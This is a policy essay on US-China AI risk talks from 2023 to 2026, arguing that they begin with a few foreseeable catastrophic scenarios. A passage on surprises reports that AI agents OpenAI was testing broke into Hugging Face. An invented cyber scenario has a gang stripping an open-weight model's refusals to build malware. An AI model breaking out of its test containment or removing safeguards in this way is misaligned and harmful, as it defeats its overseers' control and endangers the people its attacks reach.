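# Choosing a small set of foreseeable catastrophic AI scenarios as the agenda for US-China talks

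## How the United States and China came to discuss AI risks

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments first held official talks on the dangers of AI in 2024, then let them lapse for two years. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a line over which either government can warn the other of a serious AI incident. The two governments have not published a common list of the dangers they plan to discuss.

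Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and unofficial talks between experts and former officials Track II. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in it, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue is useful because participants can try out ideas on where the two countries' policies might overlap, and both governments can deny any part in the result. But participants cannot commit either government to anything. Commitments come from Track I talks, which have a short record on AI.

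### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

In November 2023 President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. Much of the public information about what followed comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), which draws on accounts from four people who attended the later session in Geneva and from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, saw a need for some cooperation and were sincere in authorising talks. He also thought that they felt far less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

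American and Chinese officials met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024, with roughly nine people on each side (The Japan Times, 2024). Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, led the American side, according to The Washington Post. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China's science ministry, industry ministry, planning commission and internet regulator attended in support, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter post *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

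Each government then issued its own official summary of the meeting. Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans said they were concerned about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, above all export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China. Developers need very large numbers of these chips to train frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to hold China back. The meeting produced no joint statement or common project.

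Four attendees gave the Los Angeles Times a less favorable account of the talks than the readouts had. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. According to the magazine article *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, the Chinese refused to discuss safety at all unless Washington first lifted the chip controls.

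Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, attributes the failure to the people each side sent. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, puts more weight on preparation. He called the session "shambolic" in the Brookings conversation because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

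The named critics are all American, and the contrast between technicians and diplomats is slightly oversimplified. Chinese agencies with technical duties did attend, and the two leaders of the American delegation were security officials. The two sides differed in who was in charge and in what they thought an AI dialogue was for. In Geopolitechs' reading, the Chinese Foreign Ministry saw it as a major part of the wider relationship, much as climate talks had once been, while the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. On that reading, Chinese diplomats had good reason to raise chips, and the Americans had good reason to consider them a distraction.

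Former US officials still disagree about what the Chinese delegation believed. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found American talk of extreme risk "a bit abstract" because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical applications. He also said they tend to see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that Beijing was as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as unaware of its risks, as it claimed. If Sullivan is right, putting a concrete and well-evidenced danger on the agenda could persuade Chinese officials, but if Remler is right, they already understood the danger and better evidence alone will not persuade them. Singer sees one real change since 2024. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has built its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder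 of the American developer Anthropic found its results similar to his company's.

One agreement followed the Geneva talks. Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima in November 2024, at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and the White House announced that both had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. That goes further than the White House's wording, under which a person could still make the decision on a computer's advice. On either reading, the agreement covered only nuclear weapons, and the presidents could reach it without settling what else might go wrong with AI.

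Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest. For the next year and a half, the US and Chinese governments argued about chips.

### Beijing, May 2026

In the spring of 2026, both governments began considering talks on AI again because the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had alarmed them. Just before Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it should take.

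On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the fact sheet it had issued two days earlier dealt mainly with economic ties, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The American account comes from television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that competitors find it hard to set them up together. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol of best practice to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, criminal gangs or private individuals.

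The Chinese announcement did not specify a scope, as the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* pointed out. Bessent's aim would have been awkward for Beijing to endorse, because a protocol against the spread of powerful models could burden Chinese companies more than American ones. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers have released the trained parameters that determine how the models behave. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI and Anthropic instead sell access to closed models. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned that week against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

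Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. They took four months.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead on trade, in New York. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the United States proposed at the meeting that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the eighth round of economic and trade consultations and said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it was the first within the trade mechanism. The two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva two years earlier.

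Diplomats and security officials ran the 2024 talks, but in 2026 AI came up between a treasury secretary and a vice premier who were mainly negotiating tariffs. That same week, according to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's leading requests. Having such senior economic officials discuss AI gives the talks powerful backers, but it also encourages linkage, in which progress on one issue depends on concessions on another. Singer most wants Washington to refuse a form of linkage called "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, a bargain Washington rejected in 2024.

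Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi spoke beside Trump at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The White House published the outcome in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the passages quoted by The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a communication channel for "SI incidents" and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the same two decisions in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree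 to set up AI safety channel* (2026) added that the governments would speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

The two accounts agree closely in substance but use different terms. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua kept using "artificial intelligence". In AI research, "superintelligence" normally means a future system far more capable than any human. Trump applies his term to the whole technology because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". An "SI incident" could therefore be almost anything that goes wrong with any AI system. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the fact sheet didn't define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,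 found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The governments also disagreed about how such a dialogue should relate to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that talks with other countries must not "drift toward global governance". On 28 September, Guo said in Beijing that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and regards talks with Washington as a useful addition, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July, China had launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

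### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave the most specific American agenda so far in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would share testing methods and set up direct alerts. A syndicated wire story quotes him as saying that the two sides would exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models" before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. He said the purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

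Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during that year's APEC summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, which says Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

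A day later Bessent described a more definite result. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that he counted among the trip's major achievements an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military AI. The two accounts are compatible, since control over AI in general would include control over AI in war, but only the American one contains a commitment that outsiders could try to hold a government to. Even so, neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

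### The agendas side by side

The table lists the subjects officials have publicly named alongside those Chinese scholars proposed around the time of the Beijing summit. The scholars' proposals come from the newsletter's survey of Chinese expert views. These scholars do not speak for their government, but they help shape its debate.

| Subject | US officials | Chinese officials | Chinese scholars |
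|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful models in the hands of non-state actors | Bessent's stated aim in May | Not in the published accounts | Xiao Qian (Tsinghua): cyber and biological attacks |
| Testing of models | Bessent in November: best practice before release | Not in the published accounts | Xiao and Cai: exchanges on evaluation methods |
| Human control | Human judgment over the technology; a person in every major military decision | AI always under human control | Sun Chenghao (Tsinghua): detailed rules that build on the nuclear statement |
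| Incident alerts | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Xiao and Cai: incident reporting and crisis communication |
| Benefits of AI | "Risks and benefits" | "Risks and benefits"; "AI for good and for all" | Sun: climate change, public health |
| Chip controls | Tightened in November | Objection in 2024; a leading request in September 2026 | Not in the proposals surveyed |

The incident channel is the only agreed mechanism that appears in both governments' official accounts, and neither government has published a rule for when to use it. On human control, the two governments share only a phrase. The term "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover any topic, including those that made the Geneva session fail.

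The scholars' views are much closer to Bessent's list than their government's statements are. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wants the two countries to work on narrow issues where both plainly share the risk. She also worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Cai says China would exchange methods only on equal terms and would not submit to procedures that the United States alone had defined. On the American side, industry insiders have likewise advised the Trump administration to seek targeted deals on specific risks, modeled on the nuclear statement, according to the Los Angeles Times.

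### The November exchange and the Miami summit

Whether the exchange promised for November took place depends partly on what the promise meant. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. No announcement or news report of a working session between officials had surfaced by early December. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks afterwards mentions one. Officials may have met in private. The White House may also never have had a separate session in mind. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the White House could say it kept the promise. The Chinese wording, a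 "next round" of the dialogue, fits that reading less well.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the G20 summit of major economies, which the United States is hosting. Published expectations for the meeting concern trade, chiefly tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so if AI comes up in Miami, the two presidents will probably discuss it with each other, before a working agenda has been written.

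## What a risk scenario is and why talks might begin with a few

A dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI leaves officials free to discuss almost anything. They could narrow it by starting from a few scenarios. A scenario is a short account of one possible event, and negotiators can work with it when it specifies:

- the actor, meaning the person, group or agency whose action starts the event;
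- the AI system, described by what it can do and who controls it;
- the trigger, the moment at which an ordinary situation turns dangerous;
- the path to harm, step by step from the trigger to the people who get hurt;
- the decisions each government then faces, and roughly how long it has to make them.

A risk scenario for a company's safety team could describe only the harm, but one for diplomats also needs to include the decisions governments would face, because one government's best move depends on what the other does or knows.

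The scenarios that matter here are foreseeable and catastrophic. An event is foreseeable if people can describe today how it could result from capabilities that AI systems have already shown or will probably show soon. It does not have to be likely. An event is catastrophic if it would cause mass death or damage on a national scale.

Officials more often put other kinds of item on an agenda, and each kind leaves them with something to settle.

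| Kind of item | Example | What officials still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk category | "Cyber" | Who attacks whom, and whether the two governments are victims or suspects |
| Principle | "Human control" | Which decisions a person must make, and what counts as making them |
| Mechanism | A hotline | Which events justify a call |
| Forecast | "A one in ten chance of a major AI-enabled attack by 2028" | What anyone should do about it |
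| Scenario | A gang's AI-built malware stops bank payments in both countries | Whether the event is typical of the wider danger |

Both governments can quickly endorse a category or a principle, as they have on human control, but working through a scenario takes longer. Suppose a computer reports an incoming missile and an officer has four minutes to confirm it. Officials who have to say whether that officer is "in control" will learn more about each other's position than they would from another joint affirmation. Two delegations can also work out what they would do if an event happened even if they disagree about how likely it is, whereas a forecast is useful only to people who accept its probability.

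### "Cyber risk" as a scenario

Experts in both countries want the dialogue to cover cyber risk. An invented scenario within that category might run as follows.

> A ransomware gang in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model, trains away its refusals and runs it on rented servers in the United States. The gang uses the model to find a flaw in payment software that American and Chinese banks rely on. It intends to lock one bank's systems, but its code spreads by itself, and within a day card payments and payrolls stop across much of both countries. American investigators recognise the Chinese model, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers, and each team has some reason to suspect the other government. Washington must decide whether to retaliate or ask Beijing for help finding the gang, and Beijing must decide whether to share what its banks have learned about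 the flaw.

The most obvious advantage of the payments scenario is that neither government is the attacker, so both delegations start from the same position, with banks that cannot pay people. If the agenda item were just "cyber", American officials would have every reason to repeat their allegation that Chinese hackers have planted malware in American transport, power and water systems, one of the standing complaints described in China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

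Officials can also answer questions about the scenario, such as which office in Beijing would take the call and what evidence would persuade American investigators that the Chinese state was not involved. They can say whether either government would disclose the flaw, knowing that its own hackers might want to use it.

Drafters can also change one part of a scenario at a time. If Chinese officials object to the use of a Chinese model, as they might well do, the drafters could replace it with a stolen American model and check whether any government would decide differently. If none would, the model's nationality only added an accusation, and they can leave it out. Otherwise, they have found a real disagreement and know which detail causes it.

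### Who has proposed scenarios

Six months after the Geneva session, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University suggested in *AI: What Should Be Discussed?* (2024) that the official dialogue include "response strategies in specific scenarios". They expected this to move attention from bilateral disagreements to common challenges. Scenarios were one technique in a very broad agenda that included algorithmic bias, unemployment, climate governance and drug trafficking.

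In May 2026, Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises", particularly on system failure and misinterpretation. That June, in the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun recommended breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps of deployment and decision, so that experts could look for the specific risk at each step. China-US Focus had already recommended "practice rather than principles" for unofficial talks and singled out past simulations of AI-related conflict as especially valuable.

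All of these writers treat scenarios as a tool for talks whose agenda is set in some other way. Using a handful of scenarios as the opening agenda would combine that tool with the narrow scope that several other writers want. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for a "short, manageable list" of risks. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, would begin with one or two areas. The two governments may also have wanted a narrow scope, since Fudan University relays a Wall Street Journal report from the spring that they had narrowed their topics to three specific risks.

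### The argument for a short list

One reason to begin with a few scenarios is that AI is such a broad subject. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published between the Woodside summit and the Geneva session, observed that in many US-China meetings "AI" does not mean anything specific. It can refer to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, facial recognition, chatbots or "a potential robot apocalypse". In their readouts from Woodside, the White House wrote of addressing the risks of advanced AI systems, while Xinhua recorded only an agreement to establish a dialogue. Brookings advised officials to pick concrete, tractable problems, and warned that they might otherwise create another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances". It named chip controls and Chinese domestic surveillance as the most likely diversions, and chip controls did take over much of the Geneva session.

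This is a good reason to narrow the agenda, but it doesn't yet favour events over topics. Brookings itself recommended three "baskets" of issues: military uses, data sharing, and compatible ways of labelling AI-generated content. The trouble with choosing by topic is that the two countries share too many concerns for overlap to narrow the list much. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is based on a line-by-line reading of 44 government and company documents from the two countries, in the original languages. It graded how far the two sides' concerns overlapped and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

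This overlap suggests that the two countries have concerns in common, but it covers nearly every risk on the study's list, so it does little to help negotiators choose which ones to discuss. The evidence is also dated. The study uses documents gathered in April 2024, about two thirds of them Chinese, and many of the American passages came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded.

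#### Working without agreed definitions

Agreeing on terms is slow. The Tsinghua and Brookings experts have held 14 rounds of talks since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues. Officials on a summit timetable are unlikely to repeat that exercise. If they skip it and sign a text anyway, the wording may hide a disagreement. Kimmel gives the example of Xi's phrase "secure and controllable", which could refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology industry against foreign threats.

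He also recalls a 2015 agreement in which each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of giving its companies an advantage. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

A delegation can assess a concrete event with much less preparation. It can read the payments scenario at home and ask whether its own banks would fail, whether it would want a warning, and whether it could catch the gang alone, all without a definition of "AI safety". The 2024 nuclear statement is some evidence that this works. The Japan Times reported that both sides at Geneva stressed their wish to prevent "nightmare scenarios" such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Six months later, Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither country made its own restraint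 conditional on the other's. Each had already decided that the restraint was wise, so they only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. But this is a single case, and an easy one, because both governments had thought about accidental nuclear war for decades before anyone connected it with AI.

Officials will also still need definitions when they write a rule. If they want the incident channel to carry reports of "serious" incidents, they have to define "serious". Starting with scenarios postpones that work and makes it easier, because drafters can test a proposed definition against the events that both sides have already said they would want to hear about. The definition must cover at least those events.

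A scenario can hide a bias because whoever writes it chooses the culprit, and Chinese officials may distrust that choice. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) reports a widespread belief in China that American talk of AI security conceals an intention to contain the country's development. If the United States proposed four finished scenarios, each featuring a Chinese open-weight model, it would confirm that belief. The two sides would have to draft the scenarios together or each write half of them.

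#### Keeping grievances out

Chips and Taiwan will come up whatever the agenda is. So will distillation, which means training one company's model on the outputs of another's. The White House accuses Chinese developers of doing this to American models. With a short list of scenarios, the chair can set such subjects aside neutrally by asking whether they would change what either government decides in the event under discussion. For example, chip controls have no bearing on whether Beijing should share what its banks know about a software flaw.

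Past experience gives some support for starting with a few scenarios. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on mechanisms such as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when three conditions are met: meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending.

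A good agenda can keep complaints from taking over a meeting, but it gives little protection against a political crisis that cancels the next one. Kimmel recounts that China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The climate talks had nothing to do with Taiwan. Sun and Zhang argue that when the US restricts Chinese technology while asking for cooperation on AI, China becomes less willing to produce results. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session.

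#### Whether habits carry over

The most ambitious claim is that practice on a few cases prepares officials for others. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Xiao expects small steps to build familiarity between experts and gradually reduce mistrust. This could work because officials who had talked through the payments scenario would know who their counterparts are, what those counterparts may legally disclose and how long it takes them to get an answer approved. That knowledge would help in an emergency nobody had planned for.

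The strongest counterexample comes from a crisis in which the two countries already had a hotline. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, but Kimmel reports that the Chinese military did not connect the call. Those who believe habit matters can reply that the two militaries had set up the hotline but had not learned to use it. It is at least as plausible that Beijing did not want to talk, in which case more practice would not have helped.

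Xiao gives a deeper reason for doubt. She writes that Western security officials tend to think rules and transparency build trust over time, whereas Chinese diplomacy more commonly treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. An official who holds the Chinese view would not see success on a small case as a reason to attempt a larger one. Xiao believes AI is beginning to change this outlook because its failures cross borders whether or not governments trust each other. She therefore wants limited cooperation that aims at a shared understanding of risk and leaves trust aside.

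The evidence that discussing a few scenarios leads governments to discuss other risks is too weak to base an agenda on. The two governments should choose scenarios worth discussing for their own sake and treat any wider habit of discussion as a bonus.

### Surprises and vivid detail

A list of foreseeable events will leave out whatever nobody foresaw. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own.) The general danger had been foreseen. Siddiqui and colleagues note that Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings, had earlier agreed on "red lines" that included AI systems copying themselves without permission. But hardly anyone drafting a scenario would have thought that an open-source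 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai would help contain the intrusion, as Xiao says it reportedly did. A scenario that treated China only as a worried bystander would have prepared American officials poorly for talks about the incident.

Governments also tend to respond more to surprises than to lists. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that many of the major turning points in governing new technologies did not come from years of abstract debate, and suggests that the Mythos model had much to do with AI's return to the two governments' agenda. This is a reason to discuss concrete scenarios, but also a reason not to fix the list. Officials could revise it at every session and leave time for whatever has happened since the last one. They could also spend more effort on the decisions in a scenario than on its plot, because tracing an attack, warning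 the other side and holding back from retaliation would matter in many other events.

Detail creates a subtler problem, because it makes a story more convincing but less probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) starts from the basic rule that the chance of A and B both happening cannot exceed the chance of A happening, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The two psychologists tested whether experts follow this rule by questioning 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that Washington and Moscow would completely suspend relations that year.

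Any future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one, so the second group's estimates should have been no higher than the first's. Instead, they averaged 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe.

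The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one of the two statements. The result therefore cannot be explained by people comparing the statements and reading "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", which would have made their answers reasonable.

The same arithmetic applies to a path to harm. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before. Multiplying those chances gives the whole path a probability of about 33 percent. At 50 percent a step, it is about 3 percent. A minister who hears all five steps told well may think the event is close to certain. He may also think it more likely than "a catastrophic cyberattack by some criminal group", although that broader description includes the five-step path and every other route to the same result.

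This error matters less for choosing an agenda than for forecasting, because a scenario on the agenda has to be foreseeable but need not be likely. It still matters a good deal once governments start devoting money and attention to the list. Officials can guard against it by estimating how likely the general event is before they hear the detailed scenario, and by cutting every detail that doesn't affect a decision. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make the error much less often when asked about numbers of cases instead of probabilities, so "In how many of the next hundred such releases would this happen?" is a better question for a delegation than "How likely is this?"

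### Other places to begin

#### Testing, parallel learning and duties before release

Scott Singer would start with methods for testing models for extreme risks. He compares these tests to the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, but notes that AI tests are immature and mostly unstandardised, and that a model can change after release in ways a car does not. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that developers assign to make a model misbehave so that they can fix the weakness. He says neither side should reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge used in some tests.

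Testing methods combine well with scenarios, because testers have to decide what to test for. For the payments scenario, they could test whether a model can find a serious flaw in banking software and how easily someone can remove its refusals. But testing methods alone would not be enough, because a president can't learn from a test result what to do on the day the payments stop. Evaluation is work for engineers, and crisis decisions belong to senior officials. MacCarthy and Schonander want both groups in each delegation, to avoid another mismatch like the one at Geneva.

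*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, by Singer's Carnegie colleague Sheehan (2026), proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own systems because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Dialogue would help both do this better and let each see what the other is doing. Sheehan argues that if leaders can't see this, they will assume the other side has abandoned safety to win the race.

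Even with an adversary, Sheehan would share some methods, such as one that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He would refuse to trade safety measures for chips, and he treats binding agreements as a bonus. He doesn't expect Americans to take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks it often becomes obvious over the course of a dialogue whether the other side has seriously studied a risk. Scenarios would help show this, since a delegation that has never considered an event will struggle to explain what it would do on the second day. But parallel action isn't enough for scenarios in which each government suspects the other of an attack, because neither can manage that danger alone.

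Gilad Abiri raises a different objection to the present agenda in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026). Incident notices take effect only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Officials could reach that subject by working backwards through a scenario, asking whether the developer could have prevented each step towards harm, and at what cost. In the payments case, the developer's last good opportunity comes before it publishes the model's parameters. Beijing would therefore notice that a discussion of duties before release leads quickly to China's open-weight companies.

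#### A broad taxonomy

In May, Xiao wanted the talks to start with narrow issues. By September of the same year, she was recommending that they start by sorting risks into the categories used in the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts. These are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and "systemic" risks to society such as lost jobs and harm to children. She offers the categories as a practical framework for a more structured discussion of shared risks, instead of trying to cover every aspect of AI governance at once. She also observes that Beijing has yet to set out a clear public agenda, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items.

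For misuse, she suggests that the governments identify classes of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activity. For malfunctions, she wants a joint technical group that meets regularly. She thinks systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive subject and so the easiest place to show goodwill.

Officials could use her taxonomy to check a short list for gaps. A list of only criminal misuse scenarios, for example, would omit malfunctions. Systemic risks fit the scenario format badly. AI's effect on employment builds up over years, with no trigger and no day when one president must call the other. If the two governments want to cooperate on jobs or child safety, they should do so in a separate group with its own methods, because adding those subjects would make the list long again.

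#### Slowing or limiting development

The most far-reaching proposals would have the two governments restrain the technology itself. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss moderating the speed of frontier AI development. The think tank was responding to an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The think tank mainly argues that competition leaves no time for research on controlling AI, which needs time more than it needs money or chips.

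Beijing might agree because the Communist Party probably feels able to manage Chinese developers, and so has most reason to fear an uncontrollable system that an American company releases in a hurry. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side, rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The think tank would nevertheless open the talks with an American technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and time for Chinese questions, which suits scenarios very well. A real incident has an advantage over an invented one because nobody can dismiss it as academic, as Chinese officials did with runaway AI at Geneva. The delegations could then ask where slower development would have helped during the event. They might conclude that better containment of test systems would have been enough, so advocates of pacing cannot assume the discussion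 will support their case.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to seek agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly, without discussing export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, reply that this would turn an exchange of best practice into an arms-control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo accepts that the dialogue will not be about arms control, but thinks the governments could use it to define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too much to hope for in the next phase, and would postpone red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

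Kimmel is doubtful for another reason. China appears to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States before it will negotiate limits, and he expects it to put off negotiating limits on AI too while it is behind.

Starting with scenarios could still achieve McGuire's aim, because working backwards from a catastrophe may show both governments that a particular limit would have prevented it. But the scenarios need to come before any call for limits. If Washington announces at the outset that it wants limits on Chinese models, Chinese officials will read every scenario as an argument for those limits and dispute it line by line. Advocates of mutual constraints would have to let the first sessions end without agreement on any, and accept that Beijing may never go beyond discussing scenarios.

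## Which dangers are foreseeable, catastrophic and shared

Officials could write a scenario about almost anything that might go wrong with AI, so they need criteria for choosing. Three of these concern the danger itself, which should be foreseeable, catastrophic and shared. A danger that fails one of the three may still be a good subject for a regulator, a court or a later round of talks, but it is a poor choice for the first round.

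### Foreseeable

People can imagine far more events than they can trace a path to, and most events with a traceable path are still improbable, meaning that an informed person would not bet on them. A novelist can imagine an AI system that discovers a new physical force and turns it into a weapon, but nobody can list the steps. The payments scenario may never happen, but people can describe its path, from the gang's download to the missing payrolls.

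American lawmakers have used both foreseeability and probability as standards for AI harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE bill, as it stood in October 2025, applied only where harm was a "probable consequence" of what a developer did, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. New York's stricter wording makes sense for deciding whether a company is liable. Talks that waited for a catastrophe to become probable would start too late, because governments would have little time left to prepare.

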